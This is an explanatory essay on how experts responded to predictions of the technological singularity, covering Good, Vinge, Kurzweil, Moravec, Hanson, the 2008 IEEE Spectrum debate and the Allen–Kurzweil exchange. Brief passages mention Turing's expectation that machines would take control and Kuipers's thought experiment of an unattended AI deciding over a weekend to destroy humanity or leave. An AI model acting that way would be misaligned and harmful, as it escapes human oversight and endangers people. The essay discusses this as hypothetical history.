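# How experts have responded to predictions of the technological singularity and transformative AI

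## The predictions and the terms they use

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. Mathematicians and computer scientists have predicted such a point since the 1950s, usually fifteen to forty years ahead. Other researchers in computing, robotics and neighbouring fields have responded in essays, surveys, panels and bets. The two sides have often argued about different things, because "singularity" covers several claims that need different evidence. Most of the replies challenge four people: the British mathematician I. J. Good, the American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

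### Good's intelligence explosion

The thought that machines might overtake people quickly is nearly as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to 1951, when Alan Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip people before long and, at some stage, to take control. Good supplied a mechanism, first in 1959 and then in the version everyone cites. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

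1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore a better designer than the people who built it, so it could design a machine better than itself.
4. That machine would be a better designer again, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

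Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

Good's argument does not specify how much better each machine is than the last, or how long each takes to design. If every generation brought half the gain of the one before, each machine would still improve on its maker, but progress would level off. The computer scientist Toby Walsh later developed this objection. Good also starts from a machine far above human level and does not explain how people would get there from a machine that only equals them. The philosopher David Chalmers later supplied that step. According to a summary of his paper, *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"*, people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can extend, such as machine learning, and extending it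 will then produce AI above human level. Copying a brain in software might not be extendable in this way.

Good described a route to the first machine in an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times more, and one with a baby Newton's only a little more again. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. He guessed this would happen in 1978. He allowed that machine intelligence might have a limit, in which case computers would translate languages and write uninspired poetry at great speed, but he bet against such a limit. By 1965, in *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he said only that the machine was "more probable than not" within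 the twentieth century. Both dates passed without such a machine. His guess that the first one would use vast artificial neural circuitry looks much better, since today's leading systems are artificial neural networks. The missed dates don't undermine his four-step argument, which concerns what follows once the machine exists.

### Vinge's dates

Vinge first put the idea in print in a 1983 opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. Critics respond to the paper he gave at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). It predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Charles Platt, a fellow writer, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results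 in thirty years for thirty years, so Vinge also gave specific dates. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away.

He saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, large networks might "wake up" together with their users, interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain. The first three depend largely on hardware, and he based his dates mainly on its steady improvement. But he expected many false starts in developing the software, so that self-aware machines would arrive only after hardware had far exceeded the brain's power.

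Vinge called the event a singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. Greater-than-human intelligence would drive progress, including the creation of still more intelligent machines, and changes that people had expected to take a million years might happen in the next century. Unlike most forecasters, he also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could no longer automate their increasingly complex work.

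### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Unlike Vinge, whose argument depends on one event, the arrival of a superhuman mind, Kurzweil argues from a trend that he believes has run since life began. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) claims that technological progress is exponential because each advance supplies better tools for making the next, and because success attracts money, which speeds progress further. Each technology follows an S-curve (slow growth, fast growth, then a plateau), but a new one takes over as the old one flattens. He counts the silicon chip as the fifth such technology in computing, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors.

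Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it grows exponentially. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate itself rises. The argument depends on the second assumption, that twice the computing power yields new knowledge twice as fast, however much people already know.

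As evidence, he plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 machines from across the twentieth century. This speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. The line therefore curved upward even on a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line.

Kurzweil first predicted in 1999 that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that it could converse by text without anyone being able to tell it from a person. In 2005 he put the Singularity at about 2045. He repeated both dates in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) and wrote that the world had kept to schedule. Kurzweil has a bet on the 2029 date with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 524 people have answered *Before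 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* (2020), and their combined estimate has put Kurzweil's chance of winning at 85%.

The 2045 date has weaker support. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, reconstructs the reasoning from Kurzweil's 2005 book. By its account, Kurzweil estimates the computing power of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He calculates that industry will build that much new capacity every year in the early 2030s, and a billion times as much by the mid-2040s, when he places the Singularity. AI Impacts could find no reason to place it at the billionfold mark rather than at the point of equality, more than a decade earlier.

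Kurzweil's own later figures raise a further difficulty. In the reconstruction, the computing power that $1,000 buys rises from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ calculations per second between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, which is thirty doublings in perhaps thirteen years. But Kurzweil gives the current doubling time as about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001, and he told Science Friday in an interview about the book that the long-run line was "absolutely straight" on a logarithmic graph. Thirty doublings at sixteen months each take forty years. Growth has remained exponential, but it has not accelerated as the hardware argument for 2045 requires.

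Kurzweil also means something milder by "singularity" than Vinge did. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, compared it to the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and denied that it involved infinite growth or a single moment. He expected people to keep up with their machines by merging with them. He agreed that computing power alone is not enough and that someone must also work out the software of intelligence. He expected brain science to supply that software, and his best-known critics disputed this.

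### A roboticist's estimate

Many of the sceptics in this history are roboticists, but Moravec, one of the boldest early forecasters, was a roboticist too. He worked on mobile robots at Carnegie Mellon University and estimated the brain's computing power by comparing robot vision with the eye.

In *Rise of the Robots* (1999), Moravec estimated that matching the human brain would take about 100 trillion computer instructions per second. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which does some image processing before anything reaches the brain. He reckoned that it checks about a million small regions of the image for an edge or a movement ten times a second, which makes 10 million detections a second. His own vision programs needed at least 100 instructions per detection, so matching the retina would take about a billion instructions per second. The whole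 brain weighs 1,500 grams, some 75,000 times as much as the 0.02 grams of retina doing this work. Scaling up by weight gives 75 trillion instructions per second, which Moravec rounded to 100 trillion.

Nobody knows whether a gram of brain does as much computing as a gram of retina, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had already changed a good deal. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that he began in the 1970s with one trillion, based on a count of switching operations. In the 1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got ten trillion. Scaling by volume gave him a hundred trillion. He had one outside check, the chess computer Deep Blue, which had just beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) rated Deep Blue at a thirtieth of the brain's power and thought it plausible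 that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. The match is suggestive at best, because nobody has measured how much of his brain's power Kasparov could apply.

Kurzweil counted connections between neurons and estimated the brain's computing power at 20,000 trillion calculations per second, 200 times Moravec's number. If computing power doubles every year, even a 200-fold difference delays the predicted date by less than eight years.

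Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 trillion instructions per second before 2030, a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities by 2040, and robots that surpass people well before 2050. He also expected person-sized robots with the minds of lizards to be doing almost any simple chore by 2010, which did not happen. A revised version of the article, Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008), kept all these dates, even though 2010 was only two years away. It raised the computing power that a useful mobile robot needs from 1,000 million to 10,000 million instructions per second, though both versions describe the power needed as that of a guppy's brain.

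Moravec reported that many veteran AI researchers at the time scoffed at a timeline of a few decades and thought a few centuries more believable. He replied that AI had stood still because researchers' computers had not become faster. From 1960 to 1990, they worked with machines that ran about one million instructions per second. He pictured human abilities as a landscape that rising water slowly floods. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and had flooded long before, chess and theorem proving were foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks that would flood last.

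### What counts as arrival

These forecasters were dating different events, and the modern vocabulary has not cured the problem. Three terms recur.

*Transformative AI* means AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system could have this effect despite gaps in its abilities. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that matches people across most or all cognitive work. Definitions differ on whether it must match them at most of this work or all of it, and on whether physical work counts. *High-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, is the term for human-level AI in surveys of researchers. In the AI Impacts surveys, it means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

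The wording of a question can change the predicted date by decades. In a 2023 AI Impacts survey, AI researchers' combined answers gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047. The same survey asked about the full automation of labor, the point when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave an even chance of that by 2116, 69 years later, although the two questions ought to have similar answers because an occupation is made up of tasks.

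### Four separate claims

A person who says "the singularity is near" is usually asserting four things at once:

- *Possibility*: a machine can match human intelligence.
- *Timing*: one will do so by some stated date.
- *Runaway self-improvement*: AI systems will then do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which will do the same, at an ever faster pace. The loop alone goes by the name of recursive self-improvement; an intelligence explosion is the loop running away.
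- *Speed of social change*: the world outside the laboratory will change about as fast.

Experts have long accepted that machine intelligence is possible but disagreed about when it will arrive. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at the computer maker Thinking Machines where participants generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological tissue. They disagreed widely about hardware. Some put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the brain, most thought parity was ten to forty years away, and a few suspected that computers fell short by a factor of as much as ten billion. John McCarthy, a founder of AI and Moravec's doctoral adviser, made a stronger claim about possibility than Moravec did. By Moravec's account, McCarthy thought the computers of the 1970s were already powerful enough and that the field needed a few theoretical breakthroughs, which he jokingly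 put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". His view gives no date, because no one can predict when such breakthroughs will come.

Someone can also consistently accept an early date and reject the runaway. They may expect AI to equal people by 2030 but think each further improvement will take more effort than the last. A runaway in the laboratory need not transform the rest of the world. In a note published with Good's 1962 essay, an editor warned that some scientific problems might hold up even a very capable artificial intelligence for a very long time. People can also predict a transformation without superhuman AI. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, and Vinge reads him as meaning ordinary progress, without superhuman machines.

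### AI in December 2026

Many of the replies date from years when computers could barely hold a conversation. By December 2026 AI systems work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. They have also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November. Paid work in general is a harder test. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika and colleagues (October 2025) found that the best agent managed 2.5%. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic (November 2026) reported 41.3% for its newest public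 model. That model still falls short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten, so HLMI as AI Impacts defines it has not arrived.

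## Engineers and scientists reply to Vinge and Kurzweil, 1998 to 2008

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to test anything. He therefore invited 34 people to comment only on Vinge's version. Thirteen did, including Hanson, and Vinge replied to them all. The argument then continued for two weeks on the Extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts for radical technology met.

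The thirteen commenters were mostly futurists, philosophers and science-fiction writers, and did not represent the profession. Moravec, Good and Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, were invited but did not comment. None of the thirteen argued that human-level AI was impossible. Vinge remarked on this because his audiences had usually balked at the idea that it was possible.

### Whether the future is unknowable

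Vinge had written that the world after the singularity would be unknowable, and that people would understand its inhabitants about as well as goldfish understand people. This claim drew more objections than anything else he said. Hanson answered that goldfish fail to understand people because they can't think abstractly, and that a creature that can should manage at least a general grasp of minds cleverer than its own. The quantum physicist Michael Nielsen pointed out that no machine, however clever, can send signals faster than light or solve certain problems efficiently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that a superintelligence would keep the values its builders gave it, unless they made a serious mistake, so anyone who knew the builders' values would know something about the future.

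Vinge partly conceded and weakened his claim to "qualitatively less understandable". In *Singularity*, Hanson (1998) said he was mostly satisfied and turned to the timing, which he now thought was the central issue.

### Whether improvement runs away

Another of the thirteen, Eliezer Yudkowsky, later a leading voice on the dangers of AI, had written out a very simple case for an explosion. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research. Once computers of human ability do the research instead, the researchers speed up along with the machines. Their first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the next takes six months, and so on:

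2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years the speed is infinite. Yudkowsky called this an illustration, not a realistic scenario, but it isolates the assumption Hanson attacked, that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

Hanson replied that if research effort set the doubling time, the effect would already have appeared. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time of computer hardware had not shrunk to match. He explained that engineers make the easy improvements first. Computers had made chip designers far more capable over the decades, yet chips kept improving at the same pace because each generation was harder to design. Average IQ scores had also risen at a steady rate for a century.

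This is good evidence against the infinite version, but it doesn't rule out a milder one, because all of Hanson's cases involve modest increases in the number or ability of researchers, and none involves researchers that a company can copy by the million.

The philosopher Max More was sure that human-level AI would come, but he expected a surge in progress rather than the singularity Vinge predicted. He noted that people already have human-level intelligence and haven't worked out how to raise it. He argued that a mind that thought much faster would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, raise money and work with slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved.

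Vinge still expected a very fast transition, because computers can run simulations faster than brains can. But he also described how he might be wrong, in more detail than most of his critics had. He started from Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months. Under what he jokingly called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, the best software anyone can build would improve only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of the hardware would add the same fixed amount to what software can do, and large projects would keep failing because of their complexity.

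He would bet on Murphy if programmers went on specifying every step of what their systems did. But if the most powerful systems came to look more like animals than like engineering, he would take that as a sign that the singularity was probably on its way. That sign has since appeared, because engineers train today's leading systems on data and nobody writes out the steps those systems follow.

On the mailing list, Vinge ranked a very fast takeoff first among the outcomes. He ranked no singularity at all second, because people might never learn to manage the complexity of software. Hanson was disappointed. He concluded that Vinge meant little more by "singularity" than big changes once superhuman minds exist, and that Vinge would not defend his opinions about speed.

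### The wish for immortality

By 2008 Kurzweil had become the critics' main target, and the predictions had grown to include living indefinitely as software. In June of that year IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, published a special report, *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), which combined essays by scientists and journalists with short answers from well-known technologists. In his editorial, *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette argued that people have always longed to escape death and that the singularity offers them a way out, which is why some call it "the rapture of the geeks". He thought believers predict a conscious computer within about 25 years because one 400 years away is no use to someone who is afraid of dying. The science journalist John Horgan likewise ended his essay on the brain by calling the singularity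 a religious vision rather than a scientific one.

Others had compared the singularity with a religion before Zorpette, and some of the best evidence for the comparison came from sympathisers. In 1998 the novelist David Brin placed the singularity in a long line of hopes for transcendence, along with Marxism and the space colonies of the 1970s. He said he believed in it anyway, because the alternative was too awful to accept. Vinge suspected that his own inner needs had led him to the subject. He also warned that many successful ideologies had combined the claims "this is good" and "this is inevitable", whether or not they were true.

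At least some people do have this motive. It does not affect Good's argument, because his premises are about machine design and are true or false whatever his readers hope for. Motive matters more when a forecast rests mainly on someone's judgement, as predicted dates often do. A date that falls just within the forecaster's own life expectancy deserves some suspicion. But the charge fits Vinge badly, since in his 1993 paper he expected the human era to end.

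Zorpette mainly disputed the date and the promise of eternal life. He accepted that the brain is a computer and that people would eventually build a conscious machine. In Zorpette and Horgan's report, the neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi agreed that such a machine would come and proposed a test for it, in which the machine is shown a picture and asked to describe concisely what is happening in it. They wrote that no program in 2008 came close to passing. AI systems now describe pictures this way routinely, but people still dispute whether any of them is conscious.

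### Whether exponentials end in time

In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann denied that technological progress was accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics, the atomic bomb and the computer. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen mainly the spread of computing.

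Readers objected that the result depends on which inventions one counts. One reader at first shared Nordmann's impression, but disagreed after listing what had changed since about 1957. The same reader added that a self-improving machine doesn't require technology to have accelerated in the past. That is right, so Nordmann's objection applies to Kurzweil's argument, which relies on past acceleration, but not to Good's.

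Nordmann also argued that believers apply the growth curve of computer chips to fields where nothing guarantees such growth. His example was the link between brain and computer. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute by thought, and by 2006 they could send 40, or five letters. If that rate of progress continued, the argument went, such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. Nordmann replied that users had to concentrate hard to send those bits, and that nobody could remove that burden without knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to events in the brain.

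The extrapolation is even weaker than he made it look, because its two measurements fit exponential and linear growth equally well. The link went from 2 bits a minute to 40 in four years, a twentyfold increase. If it kept multiplying at that pace, it would reach 6,000 bits a minute, or about 150 words, by around 2013. If it instead gained the same number of bits every year, it would carry about 170 bits a minute, or four words, in 2020.

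The futurist Alexander Chislenko had made a similar point in Hanson's discussion. He once worked out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Nobody believes that forecast, because everyone knows roughly when children stop growing. All exponential trends end, but sceptics also need a reason to think the technological trend will end before machines overtake people.

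Nordmann gave such a reason for brain interfaces, and for chips he cited physical limits and the industry's fear that it was close to reaching them. Sixteen years later, computing power per dollar was still growing exponentially, according to Kurzweil's figures.

Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, was also sceptical, though he didn't base his doubts on the law coming to an end. He thought the singularity was unlikely, at least for a long time, and admitted that he didn't know why he felt that way. He added that evolution had given people more than intellect, and he didn't see how machines would match all of it, including hands, even if they became more intelligent than people. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw no reason at all to expect a singularity. He wrote that being able to picture a future is not evidence for it, and that the domed cities and jet packs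 of his childhood had never arrived. Those examples show only that some vivid forecasts fail, which nobody disputes. His stronger point was that processing power is not "pixie dust", meaning that faster computers don't solve problems by themselves, though Kurzweil had already conceded this.

Other contributors were less dismissive. John Casti, who builds computer simulations of human systems, thought the idea was sound and only the date was uncertain. Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, expected machines more intelligent than people, perhaps soon, but not runaway growth, because exponential growth uses up resources exponentially. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter doubted that the singularity would happen in the next couple of centuries. Estimates still varied widely when IEEE Spectrum questioned another group nine years later. Crowder (2017) reports that their estimates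 for a computer as capable as the human brain ran from 2029 to "maybe many hundred years".

### Overnight or over decades

Vinge wrote the last essay in the 2008 issue. In a passage that Gizmodo quoted, he imagined an experiment that finally succeeds and transforms the world within hours. He thought this possible partly because malicious software such as the Slammer worm spreads quickly, and partly because early humans changed their surroundings far faster than other animals did. Neither comparison shows that the change could happen within hours, because a worm spreads by copying itself, which is much easier than designing something better, and the rise of humans took many thousands of years.

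In *What about the Singularity?* (2006), the robotics researcher Kuipers admitted that on some days the technologies he worked with frightened him. He imagined his group building a human-level AI around noon on a Friday, then going out to celebrate and leaving it running until noon on Monday. If it thought a million times faster than a person, those 72 hours would give it more than 8,200 years of thinking time. By Monday it might have decided to destroy humanity, or it might simply have left.

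Kuipers thought the machine would more probably have gone mad with boredom, so he didn't worry much, but he would not rule the danger out. The factor of a million comes from the speed of electronics, and he conceded that the brain makes up for some of its slowness by doing far more at once. More's objection also applies here, because the machine would have 8,200 years to think but only three days to run experiments.

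Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in *I, Rodney Brooks, am a robot* (2008) that powerful AI won't spring from a sudden "big bang" and is already evolving alongside people. He reasoned that people are machines, so other machines can in principle have human-level intelligence, emotions and even consciousness. But he expected machines to improve generation by generation under ordinary economic pressures, which would make the singularity a period rather than an event. He also expected people to build the same technology into their own bodies and so stay ahead of the machines.

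In Zorpette and Horgan's report Brooks lists four abilities that an artificial general intelligence would need, by which he means a machine with thought and consciousness recognisably like a person's:

- the object recognition of a two-year-old
- the language of a four-year-old
- the manual dexterity of a six-year-old
- the social understanding of an eight-year-old

Brooks thought building a machine with all four might take 10 years or 100, and he strongly suspected that true AI would not arrive before 2030. He later moved his date to 2200 and then to 2300.

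Much of what he predicted has happened. AI arrived as a series of commercial products, each better than the last. But most are software rather than robots, and their command of language is now far beyond a four-year-old's. His assurance that people will stay ahead of AI is the weakest part, since it assumes they can upgrade their brains as fast as companies upgrade software.

In his essay Vinge stood by 2030 as his latest date, barring a catastrophe. Brooks had named the same year from the opposite side. Vinge agreed with Nordmann that anyone who forecasts from trends alone invites embarrassment, and he conceded to Brooks that the whole project might fail if thought turned out not to be computation. Hanson, who found the issue saddening, noted that Vinge was the only contributor who replied to the others.

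### Fast growth without a runaway

Hanson had argued against runaway self-improvement in 1998. Ten years later he made one of the boldest forecasts in the magazine, and he did it without relying on a runaway. In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he divided human history by how long the economy took to double. Hunters and gatherers needed about 250,000 years, farmers about 900, and the industrial world about 15. Each change of era therefore multiplied the growth rate, by roughly 250 and then by 60. Another jump of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. (The article puts it at a week to a month, which doesn't match its own figures.)

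A pattern drawn from two jumps is thin evidence, and Hanson conceded that nobody understands the industrial one well. His economic mechanism is stronger, and it works as follows:

1. Human time is the scarcest input in the economy. Wages take about two-thirds of all income in rich countries.
2. If machines could do most mental work as well as people, companies could produce a new worker by making a copy, which takes far less time than raising and educating a child.
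3. The cost of a worker would then fall as quickly as the cost of computing.
4. A faster-growing economy would use more computers and spend more on developing them, so computers would also improve faster.

Hanson's account does not require machines to be smarter than people or to redesign themselves. He guessed that the best way within a century to get machines that can do human work was to copy a human brain in software. The leading AI systems have come from machine learning instead, but his mechanism works with any machine that can do the work. It remains untested because AI does not yet match people across most paid work.

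Hanson was also less confident than he appeared in print. By his account, he wrote in his last draft that such a break "may follow", but the published version has him expecting it. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) had read the historical trends as pointing to a switch to fast growth in about 150 years.

### Who denied what

The magazine also printed a chart, "Who's Who in the Singularity", which graded people by how strongly they believed in it. Bostrom complained that it marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years, even though it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance of arriving by 2033. The chart also attributed to him a central argument that he did not endorse.

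A single scale from belief to doubt misplaces other contributors too. The table sorts the main replies by the claim they reject.

| Claim | Who denied or doubted it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | Nobody outright; Moore and Pinker came closest | People are more than intellect; picturing a future is no evidence for it |
| Timing | Zorpette, Horgan, Moore, Hofstadter, Brooks | The brain's complexity; breakthroughs still to come |
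| Runaway self-improvement | Hanson, More, Hawkins, Brooks | Each improvement is harder than the last; growth uses up resources |
| Speed of social change | More, Nordmann, Brooks | Institutions and experiments are slow; past progress has not accelerated |

Hanson rejected the idea of runaway self-improvement but still thought that the world economy might double within weeks. Proof that self-improvement levels off would therefore count against Good's and Vinge's predictions but not against Hanson's.

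## Paul Allen and Ray Kurzweil on whether AI must wait for brain science

Kurzweil had conceded that faster computers alone would not produce intelligence, and he looked to brain science for the missing software. In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen argued in an essay for MIT Technology Review that brain science would not provide it in time. Allen knew the field fairly well, because he had founded a brain-research institute in Seattle eight years earlier. He wrote the essay with Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for him. Kurzweil replied in the same magazine about a week later.

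### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves (2011), in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, accepted that a singularity might happen one day, but they expected it to be a very long time coming. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Superhuman AI needs better software as well as faster hardware. Today's programs would not become intelligent just by running faster.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of human cognition.
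3. Scientists have barely begun to acquire this understanding.
4. To acquire it in time for a singularity around 2045, they would have to speed up enormously.
5. They will not speed up that much, because discoveries come irregularly and because each one exposes further complexity.
6. The singularity is therefore not near.

Allen and Greaves argued that trying to copy a brain by scanning it in detail would not get around the second premise. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison to a bird. A complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight, because that also requires knowing how all the parts function together.

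Allen and Greaves call the second reason in premise 5 the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. The brain is an extreme case. In an extract that Kling reproduces in *The Complexity Brake*, Allen and Greaves contrast it with a computer, whose memory consists of billions of identical transistors. Evolution and the environment have refined each brain circuit individually, so a discovery about one may be little help with the next. Kling thought that cancer research and macroeconomics had run into the same brake. One of his readers objected that the world had looked hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it.

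Allen and Greaves had allowed for both possibilities. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they expected the brake to release one day, since the brain is a finite set of neurons that obeys physical laws, and they said that powerful new theories would help set the pace of progress. They therefore disputed only the date. But they did not estimate how strong the brake was, and without an estimate it is hard to conclude from slow progress that the singularity will not arrive by 2045.

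### Kurzweil's reply

In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), Kurzweil began by complaining that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*, the 2005 book whose title Allen's essay parodied. Kurzweil had written the book partly to answer people who said that software was not progressing or that the brain was too complicated. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that reprinted much of both essays, judged Allen the more realistic of the two.

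Allen and Greaves had said that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law, and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil compared the law to the laws of thermodynamics. Nobody can predict the path of a single gas particle, but the behaviour of the whole gas is highly predictable. Similarly, he argued, nobody can predict what a particular project or inventor will achieve, but the price and capacity of information technology as a whole follow a smooth curve. The comparison establishes that a total can be predictable when its parts aren't, but not that this is true of information technology. Physicists can derive the behaviour of a gas from the mechanics of enormous numbers of particles, whereas Kurzweil had only five generations of computing hardware as evidence.

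Kurzweil also repeated his point that a new technology takes over when an old one, such as the vacuum tube, reaches its limit. This is fair for computing. *The Singularity Is Near* charts an exponential rise in microprocessor clock speeds, which stopped at about the time the book came out. Engineers began putting more processors side by side, and computing power per dollar kept growing. But *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* argues that he chose his examples selectively and that plenty of technologies have not followed his law. In any case, a smooth curve for the price of computing does not address Allen and Greaves's second premise, which is about knowledge.

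Kurzweil did address knowledge in his argument from the genome, which contains the brain's inherited design. In a dispute a year earlier, he had put the genome's size at 800 million bytes, or about 50 million with the repetition compressed, according to Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or two million for every byte of the compressed genome, so the genome can't specify them one by one. Kurzweil concluded that the brain must be highly repetitive, with about a billion similar pattern-recognising units in the cortex, and that Allen was wrong to treat every circuit as unique.

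Allen and Greaves had written that evolution *and the environment* refined each circuit, and the size of the genome doesn't limit what the environment adds. Kurzweil had already faced this objection from Skepticblog. He granted that experience adds a great deal of information, but pointed out that AI systems can learn too.

A short design may also be very hard to understand. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, Kurzweil had explained that the genome specifies processes that start from randomness and then organise themselves. (He put its useful content there at 23 million bytes, less than half his later figure, but the difference doesn't matter to an argument with a factor of a million to spare.) The length of such a design doesn't determine how long it will take to work out what it does. So the genome argument weakens the claim that the brain is endlessly complicated, but it doesn't support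 any particular date.

Lastly, Kurzweil denied that he wanted to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding it. He expected researchers to learn how each type of neuron works and how the brain's functional modules connect, and engineers to borrow the methods they found. He said these methods would "accelerate" work in AI, but added that much of that work had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. He gave this last point little emphasis, though it was his best answer. If AI had come so far without brain science, premise 2 needed a much better defence than Allen and Greaves had given it.

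### Three routes to the software

Four years later AI Impacts took the essay apart. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument more generously than the numbered version above, because it allows three ways to get the software:

- a detailed scientific understanding of the brain
- a way to duplicate brains
- something equivalent to a brain, built from scratch

On this reading, Allen and Greaves have to rule out all three routes before 2045. AI Impacts left the matter open, but found the support weakest for the essay's claim that progress in brain science and AI is too slow. People with at least as much expertise disagreed, and the essay offered only descriptions of slow progress, not the measurements it needed.

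Allen's case against building AI from scratch was particularly weak. The best evidence for the complexity brake is that neurons look more varied the more closely scientists examine them. This is evidence that brains are hard to understand, but someone building a different kind of machine may never face that problem, much as aircraft designers didn't have to explain feathers.

Some readers saw this at once. On a discussion thread about the essay, *Why the singularity is hard and won't be happening on schedule*, one commenter agreed with an earlier reader that Allen was too focused on replicating human intelligence. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, explicitly rejected premise 2, arguing that the singularity does not require understanding. His conclusion has held up much better than his reason, which was that scanners let people model and simulate systems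 they don't understand (the second route on AI Impacts's list).

### Ability without a theory

Engineers took the third route. A large language model is an artificial neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program has the network predict how a stretch of text continues, compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more probable. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then train the model further on people's judgements of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. Nobody writes down how a person understands a sentence or plans a proof at any stage of this process.

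The engineers also lacked a good theory of their own machines. Nautilus' *Don’t Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them* describes the tuning of neural networks as "largely an empirical black art" that produces structures nobody understands. It quotes Michael Nielsen, the physicist who took part in Hanson's 1998 discussion, as saying that a full understanding of neural networks might test the limits of the human mind. If he is right, AI has a complexity brake of its own, though it has not stopped engineers from building more capable networks.

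Training also changed the relation between hardware and software in premise 1. Allen and Greaves were right that running a 2011 program faster would not make it intelligent. But when a program learns, extra computing power can be used to train a larger network on more data, which produces better software. Faster hardware therefore helped improve software, which they thought it could not do. How long this will keep working is a separate dispute.

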